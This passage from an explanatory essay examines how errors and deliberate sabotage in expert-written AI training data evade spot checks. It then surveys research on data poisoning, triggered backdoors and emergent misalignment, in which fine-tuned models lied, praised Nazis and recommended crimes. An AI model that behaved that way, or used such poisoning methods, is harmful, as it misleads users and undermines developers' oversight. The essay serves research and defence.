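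The alternative is to have somebody more senior check the reviewers. OpenAI's researchers first read every GDPval task themselves and promoted the best task writers to reviewer. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, and the researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved. This should work well against sloppiness, but AI researchers can't judge the substance of a nursing or property-law task much better than any other generalist. Promoting task writers to reviewer also means that people in a small field may be checking close colleagues, who have the same training and perhaps the same mistaken beliefs.

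### Reviewing the riskiest items first

A developer can spend more on some items than on others. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 demonstrations concern drug doses and other matters where a wrong answer could injure somebody. Reviewing only these 500 three times each costs $150,000, compared with $3 million for the full set. If the 20 planted errors are spread evenly, only one will be in this group, and the cost per error found is the same as before. The reason to pay for the extra reviews is then that this error could do far more harm than the others. If somebody who wanted to do damage put half of the 20 errors in this group, a single round of review costs $50,000 and finds 4 of those 10, at $12,500 each.

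Reserving expert review for high-stakes items is a good answer to the claim that it is unaffordable, but it depends on sorting the items correctly. A generalist can easily see that a drug dose is high-stakes, but may not recognize the importance of a line in a spreadsheet formula or a default setting in a program. A specialist could, but the company is trying to save specialists' time.

Companies can also save that time by starting with simple checks. Engineers who write tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a programming benchmark, first submit a short draft and build the full task only after approval. They must then show that their own solution passes all the tests and that the unchanged code scores zero. The recorded reasons for rejecting tasks included four reference solutions that nobody had tested, a problem that a specialist shouldn't have to spend an hour finding. But another engineer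 still has to look for mistakes that the author made in both the solution and the tests.

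## What spot checks can and cannot show

A company that can't afford to review everything can review a random sample and estimate how good the rest is. The developer with 10,000 demonstrations might pay reviewers $50,000 to examine 500 of them instead of $1 million to examine them all. A sample of 500 is respectable for an opinion poll, but people who answer polls usually know whom they plan to vote for, while a reviewer who reads a wrong dose may not know that it is wrong. A spot check therefore measures how many errors reviewers notice, and the company has to estimate from this how many there are.

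### From errors found to errors present

With an error rate of p and a catch rate of d, the error rate that reviewers report is about

p × d

Suppose the reviewers find 20 wrong items among the 500, or 4%. If they catch 40% of wrong items, the true error rate is about 10% (0.04 / 0.4). The sample probably contained 50 wrong items, and the reviewers missed 30. A developer who treated 4% as the true error rate would expect 400 wrong items in the whole dataset, but the better estimate is 1,000.

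Chance makes this estimate less precise. Finding 20 errors in 500 items is compatible with reviewers finding errors in about 2.5% to 6% of items in the long run, which puts the true error rate between 6% and 15%. Uncertainty about the reviewers' catch rate matters just as much. If a company tested them on 50 items it knew to be wrong, it might learn only that they catch between 26% and 54% of errors, and that alone would put the error rate anywhere from 7% to 15%. Reviewing a larger sample reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty about the catch rate.

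False alarms push the estimate the other way. If reviewers flag a share o of all items and wrongly flag a share f of the correct ones, the error rate is

p = (o − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists make the same correction when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. With 4% of items flagged and a false alarm rate of 2%, the estimated error rate falls from 10% to about 5%. If the false alarm rate is 4%, we would expect the same 20 flags even if the dataset had no errors. A company should therefore ask a second specialist to check the flagged items before it estimates the error rate. Checking 20 items costs little, though the second specialist can be wrong too.

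### When reviewers find nothing

Suppose instead that all 500 items pass. The chance that a randomly chosen item contains an error and the reviewer notices it is p × d, so the chance that n items in a row pass is (1 − pd)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p × d is about 3. If the error rate were any higher than

3 / (n × d)

a clean result would be less than 5% likely, so statisticians treat this value as a 95% upper bound. With 500 items and a catch rate of 40%, the bound is 1.5%, or 150 wrong items among the 10,000.

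The table shows how strongly this depends on the catch rate. The last column supposes that the dataset contains 20 planted errors.

| Catch rate | Wrong items that could remain after 500 clean reviews | Chance of catching at least one of 20 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | up to 60 | 64% |
| 70% | up to 86 | 51% |
| 40% | up to 150 | 33% |
| 10% | up to 600 | 10% |

Even perfect reviewers couldn't rule out 20 planted errors with a sample of this size. If reviewers catch 40% of errors, the company would have to review about 3,500 items, for $350,000, and find no errors to rule out 20. Even a clean review of all 10,000 items wouldn't rule out five errors, because reviewers would have about an 8% chance of missing all five (0.6⁵).

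Catch rates differ by type of error, so the company needs the rate for the type it is worried about. Reviewers might notice 70% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of outdated guidelines. A sample in which they found no errors would then be decent evidence that arithmetic slips are rare, but as many as 600 demonstrations could still rely on an outdated guideline.

### Finding one of 20 planted errors

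Each planted error has a 5% chance of being in the sample and, if it is there, a 40% chance that the reviewer notices it. The chance that a 5% check catches at least one of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.4)²⁰ ≈ 33%

So the company finds none of them in two cases out of three. In the other case, it usually finds one, along with some ordinary mistakes. If 10% of the demonstrations contain careless errors, the same check finds about 20.

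The planted error doesn't stand out from the careless ones. The number of careless errors that a spot check finds varies by chance, mostly between about 11 and 29, so one more makes no visible difference. Somebody would have to plant about 450 errors to raise the expected count by nine, which would only bring it to the top of that range.

A spot check is more useful if the company follows up on the errors it finds. Suppose that 100 contractors each wrote 100 of the demonstrations, and one of them planted all 20 errors. If the company reviews the remaining work of every contractor who had an error in the sample, it will review about 18 contractors, at a cost of roughly $175,000. There is a 43% chance that the saboteur is among them, because the saboteur also makes ordinary mistakes. On average, the company finds between three and four planted errors at about $60,000 each, half what it would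 cost to find them by reviewing items at random.

The saving depends on one person having planted the errors. If 20 contractors had planted one each, the follow-up would do hardly any better than a random sample. A company could also follow up by topic, which would help if somebody had concentrated the errors on one drug.

### Judging one contractor

It is tempting to use spot checks to decide whom to dismiss, but a few items per person aren't enough. Suppose an honest contractor gets 10% of items wrong, and a perfect reviewer checks ten of them. The chance that two or more are wrong is

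1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

A company that dismissed everyone with two wrong items would lose about 260 of every 1,000 such contractors.

If reviewers caught a more realistic 40% of errors, the company would dismiss only 6% of honest contractors under this rule but miss most of the bad ones. Reviewers would notice two errors by someone who gets 30% of items wrong only about a third of the time. If ten contractors in 1,000 were that bad, the company would dismiss about three of them and 57 of the others.

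Someone who plants errors sparingly would be even harder to distinguish. Suppose a contractor's ordinary error rate is 10% and planted errors raise it to 12%. Even perfect reviewers would need about 1,500 items from that contractor to have a good chance of detecting the increase. The linguist who was lucky to finish one rubric a week would need nearly 30 years to write that many.

A company that finds two errors in ten items can reasonably check more of that person's work, but treating the errors as proof of incompetence, let alone sabotage, would be much harder to justify.

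### FrontierMath

The best-measured case of an overly favourable spot check comes from FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, built it with funding from OpenAI, which commissioned 300 of the problems. Epoch paid mathematicians roughly $300 to $1,000 to contribute, according to the blog post *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, so the work resembled a well-paid contract with a data company.

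The problems in *FrontierMath* probably went through more review than most training data does. When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced the benchmark, they explained that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch then arranged second reviews of a random subsample, and about 1 problem in 20 had an error that needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues described this as comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, and promised more expert review and larger rewards for people who reported mistakes.

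In January 2026, Epoch AI was still fixing errors one at a time. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a faulty grading program for one of the hardest problems and a mistake in the wording of another. A public sample problem also had a wording error, and several models had correctly solved the problem as written rather than the one its author intended.

Epoch then used AI to help review the whole collection. By 11 May, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%).

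The error rate was similar for the 300 problems in the main set (43%) and the 50 hardest (38%). But Epoch removed seven of the 50 hardest problems and only five of the other 300, perhaps because errors in very hard problems are more difficult to fix.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". All the models scored higher on the new version and their rankings stayed similar, as one would expect if the old version had often marked correct answers as wrong. Nobody alleges that any of the mathematicians made these errors on purpose.

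#### Why the early check fell so far short

None of these announcements explains how an estimate of 5% became 42%, but part of the reason is that the early sample was small. It contained 35 problems, according to *FrontierMath*, an encyclopedia-style article on systems-analysis.ru that summarises the project's technical report. Two of the problems had incorrect answers, six lacked a necessary assumption, and two were too easy to guess.

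Two wrong answers in 35 is about 6%, close to the announced figure, but a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 19%. Even if all 35 problems had passed, perfect reviewers could have ruled out only error rates above about 9%, and reviewers who catch 40% of errors could have ruled out only rates above 21%. The sample was much too small to establish that 5% of problems were wrong, but bad luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one Epoch later found.

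The definition of an error probably explains more. If the six problems with missing assumptions also count as errors, and no problem appears in two categories, 8 of the 35 were flawed. That is 23% (with a range of roughly 10% to 40%), which is close to the final figure. A missing assumption can easily ruin a problem, since one that works only for positive numbers has a different answer, or none, if its author forgets to say so. An announcement that led with "about a quarter of problems need changes" would have prepared readers much better for the final figure.

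The second reviewers must also have missed some errors. They found errors in 23% of the problems. If 42% were actually wrong, as in the later problems, and both checks counted the same things, the reviewers would have caught about 54% of the flawed problems. On the narrower count, they would have caught 14%. Both figures are rough, because the technical report covered an early collection of 119 problems. Mathematicians wrote most of the others afterwards, and those could have been better or worse.

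A low catch rate wouldn't be surprising. Besiroglu and colleagues quote the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers as saying that the problems he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. Epoch also gave 23 problems to eight teams of strong mathematics students and experts at MIT, who had internet access and four and a half hours. The average team solved about 19% of them, according to systems-analysis.ru. A reviewer who can't solve a problem can still follow the author's solution and check each step, but is likely to overlook an assumption that the author overlooked too.

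#### Random and targeted checks

A random sample is the right way to estimate how many errors there are, but a poor way to find them. In a recent check of MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 AI models on 5,406 questions and concentrated on 69 whose official answers were in dispute. The official answer was wrong in 63 of these, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A random sample of 69 questions would probably have included no more than one of the 63.

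But this result doesn't show that 91% of the benchmark is wrong, or that only 1.2% is. The 69 questions were chosen because they looked doubtful, and the other 5,337 may contain errors that the models didn't flag. A company that reviews suspicious items should therefore keep a separate random sample and calculate its error rate from that sample alone.

### Gold items

Companies can partly avoid the problem of imperfect reviewers by hiding gold items, which are tasks with known answers, in contractors' ordinary work. Comparing a contractor's answer with the known one takes little time, and a program can do it for multiple-choice questions. This check catches close to 100% of the errors contractors make on gold items.

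Spot checks using gold items, which are questions with known answers, work well against people who aren't trying. Someone who clicks at random on questions with four options has about a one in a million chance of getting ten gold items right. The checks also detect people who lack the knowledge they claimed, if the gold items cover the right subject. But the company has to allow for some mistakes, because a good contractor who is right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

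Gold items suit rating and labelling better than writing. When a doctor has to invent a dosing question and answer it, the company can't have the answer in advance. It can occasionally give the doctor a question of its own, but this tests how the doctor handles questions that somebody has already solved. If the gold items are older or easier than the questions developers pay for, contractors will do better on them than on their real work, and the company will overestimate the quality of its data.

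The answer keys must also be right. If 5% of them are wrong, a contractor who never makes a mistake has a 40% chance of disagreeing with the key on at least one of ten gold items. A company that had used the old FrontierMath problems as gold items would often have penalised its best mathematicians. In a narrow specialty, the people best able to check the keys may be the people the company wants to test.

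Gold items are weak protection against planted errors because they test whether somebody can and will give a correct answer when reviewers already know it. A careful saboteur answers the gold items correctly and plants errors elsewhere. If saboteurs pass as often as honest experts do, a perfect record is not evidence of honesty.

A careless saboteur might fail a spot check. Someone who planted errors in a random 2% of tasks would get at least one of 20 gold items wrong about a third of the time. But the company would usually see only one wrong answer, and many honest contractors get more than that wrong.

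If a reviewer later finds a suspicious error by other means, the expert's record of correct answers on gold items could still help show what the expert knew.

### Deterring people who want to save effort

Spot checks don't seem very good at finding errors, but they can prevent errors by making contractors work more carefully. Even a check that finds very little may be worth its cost if it has this effect.

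Economists analyse this as an inspection game, in which one person decides whether to cheat and another decides whether to check. Suppose cheating gains a contractor g, the chance of detection is q, and getting caught costs the contractor a penalty of L. A contractor who cares only about money will be honest if

q × L > g

Suppose a contractor needs two hours to write a proper demonstration but could guess the answer in half an hour. At the median advertised rate of $50 an hour, guessing saves $75 worth of time. A 5% spot check with a 40% catch rate will detect a wrong guess 2% of the time, so the penalty must be more than $3,750 (75 / 0.02) to outweigh that gain.

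Refusing to pay for the bad item is far too small a penalty. If the fee is $100, the expected loss is $2. Dismissal can be enough for someone who works ten hours a week and expects the project to last, since the $3,750 needed to deter them is seven and a half weeks' pay. It won't deter someone who expects the work to end next week. Data companies that stop projects without warning may be making their spot checks less effective, because contractors have less future income to lose.

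The penalty has to be larger still, because a spot check detects wrong answers rather than lack of effort, and even careful answers are sometimes wrong while some guesses are right. Suppose guesses are wrong half the time and careful answers 10% of the time. Guessing then raises the chance of getting caught on an item from 0.2% to 1%. To make that difference worth $75, the penalty must be at least $9,375.

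A better reviewer makes the same penalty a stronger deterrent. Doubling the catch rate from 40% to 80% halves the penalty needed, to about $4,700, and checking twice as many items has the same effect.

The company has its own incentives. Suppose a review costs $100 and catching a wrong guess is worth $1,000 to the company. With a catch rate of 40%, and ignoring ordinary mistakes, review pays for itself only if at least a quarter of the items are wrong guesses. If fewer are, the company saves money by checking less, which makes guessing attractive again. In the standard solution, both sides vary their choices. Contractors guess just often enough to make checking worthwhile, and the company checks just often enough to make guessing unprofitable. A harsher penalty doesn't reduce guessing in this solution, because the company responds by checking less.

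A company can avoid this by announcing a fixed rate of checks and keeping to it. That takes some discipline because, if the policy works, reviewers will find few guesses, and the checks will look like a waste of money to whoever sets the budget.

### Evidence from peer grading

Teachers face a similar problem when they ask students to mark one another's essays. A student who skims an essay saves time, and the teacher can't re-mark every essay. One solution, which economists call peer prediction, is to reward students based on how their marks compare with other students' marks. Another is to have a teaching assistant mark some of the essays and reward students for agreeing with the assistant.

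In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared these approaches mathematically. In their model, each student can read an essay properly or glance at it. Reading it properly takes effort and gives useful information about its quality. Glancing at it takes no effort and reveals something every student can see, such as its length or the number of grammatical mistakes.

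If students are rewarded only for agreement, they can all mark by length without reading anything. A student who then starts reading properly will agree with the others less often. Gao and colleagues proved that no scheme can rule this out if it relies only on students' reports and the teacher doesn't know in advance how those reports should be distributed. Under any such scheme, there are situations in which all the students would be better off not making the effort.

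Contractors can use a chatbot as graders can use essay length, to agree with each other without assessing the work. If several contractors paste from the same chatbot, a company that pays them for agreeing will reward the chatbot's mistakes. The comparison isn't exact, because Gao and colleagues mainly analyse a signal that takes little effort to observe and is unrelated to quality, while a chatbot is often right.

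The simplest scheme in the paper uses only the teaching assistant's marks. With probability s, the assistant also marks the essay, and the student's reward depends on how well the two marks agree. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. If reading properly costs c in effort, a checked student expects a reward of R₁ after reading properly and R₀ after only glancing. Reading properly is worthwhile once

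s × (R₁ − R₀) ≥ c

so the smallest sufficient rate of checks is c / (R₁ − R₀). This is the same calculation as the one for the contractor, where the effort was worth $75 and a penalty of $9,375 made the expected difference $1,500 per checked item. Dividing 75 by 1,500 gives 5%.

Gao and colleagues proved that a teacher who combines spot checks with peer prediction needs at least as many checks as one who uses spot checks alone to make honest effort the best outcome for the group, even though the other students' marks contain extra information. The proof covers every general-purpose peer-prediction scheme they knew of, under some fairly natural conditions. Spot checks alone also give a stronger guarantee, because reading properly is the best choice for each student whatever the others do.

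A scheme based on agreement rewards people for doing what the group does. If the group has settled into marking by length, the checks must be frequent enough to outweigh both the effort of reading and the reward for conforming. Under the simple scheme, which has no such reward, the checks only have to outweigh the effort. The researchers had earlier used such a system in a large class for three years and reported that it worked well.

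For a data company, this is a good argument for spending money on a few trustworthy checks instead of asking many contractors whether they agree. The company still has to find someone trustworthy to do the checking. Gao and colleagues allow the assistant's marks to be noisy but assume they are unbiased. A reviewer who learned the same outdated guideline as the contractor is biased toward the same error, and rewarding agreement with that reviewer would encourage it.

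### People with a cause

All of this concerns people who want to save effort. Gao and colleagues assume that a student cares about reward and effort, and uses the same strategy for every essay. Someone who wants the model to learn something false fits neither assumption. That person may work harder than an honest contractor, answer most tasks perfectly and plant errors in a few.

In the inspection game, this adds a new term to what the contractor gains. If planting an error is worth V to its author, through satisfaction or a payment from outside, detection must satisfy

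q × L > g + V

where g may now be zero or negative, since a convincing false answer can take longer to write than a true one. For somebody with a mild grievance, V might be small. The contractor who told 404 Media about sometimes choosing the worst response might have stopped if there had been a real chance of losing the job. For a committed protester, or somebody whom a foreign government pays well, V could be larger than anything a data company can take away.

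What the company can prove also limits its penalties. It could sue a saboteur or report them to the police, which would be far worse for them than losing a side job. But intent is so hard to prove that in most cases a saboteur risks only losing the job, as a careless contractor does. Someone who already plans to leave, or who expects AI to take over the work within months, risks even less.

Spot checks may also catch a saboteur too late to undo the damage. A lazy contractor who is dismissed loses future income, but a saboteur who has planted 20 errors may be content to lose the job if 19 of them stay in the dataset. The company can limit the damage by discarding or rechecking all of the person's work before anyone trains a model on it, as the Google Health team did with the worker who marked nearly every image as healthy. A lazy contractor would lose little more from this than from dismissal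 alone, but it could defeat a saboteur's whole purpose.

If the company reviews 20% of the dataset, its chance of catching at least one of the 20 planted errors rises from 33% to 81%, and at 50% it is about 99%. But even a 50% review would find only four of them on average. Whether the other 16 reach the model depends on whether the company treats those four as a reason to look further or just corrects them along with several hundred careless errors.

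## What wrong demonstrations do to a model

Suppose 16 of the 20 planted errors get past the spot checks and the developer trains a model on them. The model could become slightly worse at medicine overall. It could learn one specific false belief or unsafe habit, such as giving enoxaparin twice a day to people whose kidneys can't clear it. Or it could start behaving badly well outside medicine, for example by suggesting crimes to someone who asked how to earn money. These harms require very different amounts of bad data.

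Almost none of the evidence comes from real contractors' mistakes. Researchers usually have one model write the wrong answers, train another model on them and measure what changes, so applying the results to expert-written data involves some guesswork.

### Random and consistent errors

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever the demonstrations contain. If 100 demonstrations answer essentially the same dosing question, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the 100. If 60 are right, the right dose then gets a probability of 60%, however the errors are distributed. If the 40 errors are spread evenly over 20 doses, each wrong dose gets 2%, but if they all give the same dose, it gets 40%.

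Now suppose only 30 are right. If the errors are scattered, the model assigns each wrong dose a probability of 3.5%, and a model that always gives its most probable answer is still right every time. That same model is always wrong if the errors are consistent, because the one wrong dose gets 70%. Scattered errors can greatly outnumber the correct answers without changing the model's first choice, while a single repeated error needs only a majority to change it.

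This assumes that a model just copies frequencies. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training also favours the truth. The models trained from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that just copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability it assigned to the two. When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) gave it 59%. When a single false rule produced all the errors of a given type, they gave it 49%, so training did not favour the truth.

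The models trained on random errors also did better on new problems, getting 53% right, compared with 36% for those trained on the false rules. Some of this gap arises because random errors are split among different wrong answers, as in the dosing example. Krestnikov found that models of up to about 3 billion parameters similarly preferred the truth to random errors but not to a consistent false rule. Models did somewhat prefer the truth to one false rule of a different design, so consistency can't be the whole explanation.

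A developer fine-tunes a model that has already trained on a lot of correct medical text. This earlier training probably protects the model somewhat against both scattered and consistent errors, but these experiments can't show how much.

### Lower general skill

Models can learn quite a lot from wrong answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on worked solutions to maths and programming problems. Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model solved at most 17% of a set of competition problems after training on correct solutions written by people. Training on solutions from a larger model raised this to as much as 23%, and training on those that ended in a wrong answer also gave better results than training on the human ones.

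Training on wrong solutions may help a model, possibly because a wrong solution often contains many valid steps and because a model learns more easily from text similar to what it would write itself. Correct solutions still helped more on a number puzzle that the models could barely solve beforehand, where Gemma reached 16% after training on wrong solutions and 36% after training on correct ones.

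*Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 worked solutions, many of them wrong, with training on only the 421 correct ones. The model trained on the full set scored 50.0% on a 2025 maths contest, while the one trained on only correct solutions scored 43.3%. But the contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Removing the wrong solutions also removed more than half the data, including many of the long attempts at difficult problems. The result is a good reason not to discard hard material too quickly, but it doesn't show that wrong solutions are better training data than correct ones.

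The kind of mistake also matters. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated slips, such as a single miscalculation, but are very sensitive to errors that corrupt every later step. In the enoxaparin demonstration, mistyping the creatinine units would be an isolated slip if the later steps were right, but a false belief about the kidney threshold would lead the rest of the explanation to the wrong dose.

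Studies of reinforcement learning have reached different conclusions about how much error is tolerable. In these experiments, a wrong official answer causes the grader to reward wrong attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that most combinations of model and subject did almost as well with up to 30% of the official answers wrong as with none wrong. Alibaba's Qwen models still improved at maths and science with 70% wrong, while other combinations got worse at 50%. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found measurable losses at 20–30% and no safe level of error.

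Both could be right, since a score can be close to the clean result and still measurably below it. The training method also matters. In *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), replacing 20% of the answers to financial questions with random wrong ones lowered a small model's score by 6–7 points under one setting and by less than 1 point under another.

These rates are all far above the 0.2% in the example, where 20 of 10,000 demonstrations contain planted errors. If 500 other demonstrations contain careless errors, the planted ones raise the total error rate from 5% to 5.2%. A developer is very unlikely to notice their effect on the model's general skill, and would gain much more by reducing the careless errors.

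Most of the reassuring results also come from mathematics, where thousands of other problems follow the same rules and can outweigh the errors. But a model can't work out from correct answers about other drugs that the cut-off for enoxaparin is 30 mL per minute rather than 20.

### One false belief or habit

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change what a model learns. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber, Yang and colleagues implanted false medical information in a popular pretraining dataset. NYU Langone, the team's hospital system, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. The usual medical benchmarks didn't distinguish the corrupted models from uncorrupted ones.

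In a pretraining dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is 10 million tokens, which would fill dozens of long books. One contractor couldn't write that much. The finding that the benchmarks didn't show the damage is more relevant, because a developer who tests a batch of demonstrations by average scores could miss such damage too.

#### Does the number or the share matter?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger dataset may not dilute the effect of a fixed amount of bad data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text. Some of the training documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behavior (here, producing gibberish) that a model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

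Models of every size tested learned the planted behavior from 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, where bad demonstrations taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For Meta's Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the effect depended on the number of bad examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They also mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, but say researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of corrupting web pages.

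Some evidence suggests that whether a model picks up a false belief depends more on the share of training documents supporting it than on the number. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) looked at unsupported medical claims in models' answers and in their training text. For the two models it compared, the claims in the answers tracked the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than the number. This is a correlation in existing data, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with 72 models.

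The findings may fit together. Suppose the training data contains n wrong examples and k correct ones on some point, and that the model's existing knowledge of it is worth m correct examples. As a very rough sketch, the probability that the model gives the wrong answer is

n / (n + k + m)

A meaningless trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so a larger dataset adds no correct examples of it, and the number of wrong examples decides the outcome. For a common medical claim, a larger dataset also contains more correct statements, so the share of statements that are wrong matters.

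If m is 50 (an invented number), 20 wrong demonstrations about a drug that no other demonstration covers would give a probability of 29% (20 / 70). With 80 correct demonstrations about the same drug from other doctors, the probability would fall to 13% (20 / 150). Real learning is less smooth, as the failure with 100 documents shows, but the sketch suggests that the size of the whole dataset matters less than how many people have written about the same drug.

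#### Ten demonstrations among a thousand

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to this situation in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 ordinary demonstrations and 10 corrupted ones. The corrupted demonstrations were pieces of creative writing that contained a chosen word, such as the name of a country, or a word from a chosen category. The researchers then asked the models for more creative writing of the same kind and counted how often the chosen content appeared.

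The content appeared in an average of 39% of responses across all the versions tested. In their worst cases, 11 of the 12 models produced it in more than 70% of responses, and larger models weren't reliably safer. On unrelated tasks, it appeared in about 0.5% of responses, and scores on three general benchmarks changed by an average of 1 point. As with the medical misinformation, ordinary testing barely revealed the change.

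The ten bad demonstrations were only about 1% of the data, but none of the thousand ordinary demonstrations involved the same kind of writing, so the bad ones were all of the model's training on that task. This is much closer to a tiny specialty in which one expert writes all the data than to a popular subject with dozens of contributors.

The experiment also made the change easy to learn, because the models trained on every demonstration six times and adding a country's name to a poem doesn't contradict anything a model knows. A wrong enoxaparin dose, however, contradicts the drug's label and many other documents. The study did not test whether ten demonstrations can override established knowledge of that kind.

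A developer can search for such habits in the finished model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compared fine-tuned models with the originals. It looked first for tasks on which the predictions had changed, then for new phrases that kept recurring. The tests covered 216 models trained with 10, 30 or 50 corrupted demonstrations per 1,000 clean ones. The method detected strong effects more reliably than weak ones and rarely flagged clean models. It would probably be worse at detecting a wrong dose, because the original model also uses phrases like "twice a day" very often.

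### Broad changes in conduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, besides writing insecure code, the model praised Nazis, lied in response to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrowly bad examples.

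Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models behaved normally on the standard questions, so the insecure code was not enough by itself to cause misbehavior there. It seems to matter whether the answer looks like something only a careless or malicious assistant would give.

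#### Obvious and subtle errors

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set, did the same with secure and insecure code, and then tested every copy on 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour.

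Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When the researchers asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, for example telling people never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to recognise as wrong. On average, the subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

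If plausible mistakes cause at least as much misalignment as obvious ones, review by generalists helps less than one would expect from the number of mistakes it removes. A generalist will remove advice never to see a doctor but leave the plausible mistakes.

GPT-4o wrote all the wrong answers on request, so the experiment doesn't show what honest mistakes by doctors would do. A doctor who is wrong about one threshold is usually right in the rest of the answer, so the model may be less likely to associate the assistant with bad advice.

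#### How much bad data it took

Wang and colleagues then mixed correct and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers (1,500 examples) were subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code, it took 75% (4,500 examples), and the effect was mild. Because the total never changed, the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the share of wrong answers from the effect of their number.

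The researchers separated the model's internal activity into millions of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers still seemed normal. Artificially increasing this feature's activity made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and reducing it made misaligned models behave better.

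This suggests why narrow errors spread. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including bad ones. Training on wrong demonstrations tends to make a bad character more prominent, because that raises the probability of all the demonstrations at once. That character also has other habits, such as recommending crimes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models and traced them to web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

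In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, of which 10–90% were wrong. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong. It never became noticeable in code. This weakly supports the view that it takes a large share of bad data to cause broad harm. The paper describes the effect of 10–25% wrong data on performance as dramatic in one place and insignificant in another. Two of the researchers work for Invisible Technologies, a data company that benefits if developers worry about data quality.

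### What good data can undo

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 of these examples almost completely removed the misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to code.

This is encouraging because a developer rarely trains on one contractor's work alone. Thousands of good demonstrations usually come before, after and alongside the bad ones. Souly and colleagues likewise found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors survive a commercial model's full sequence of training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

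Later research suggests that standard questions can miss misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked the same questions with instructions to format the answer as Python code, 25% of the answers were misaligned. With these instructions, 22% were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and some were still misaligned when it made up 5%.

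The same happened outside programming. The researchers trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 9% were when the user was on a fishing trip.

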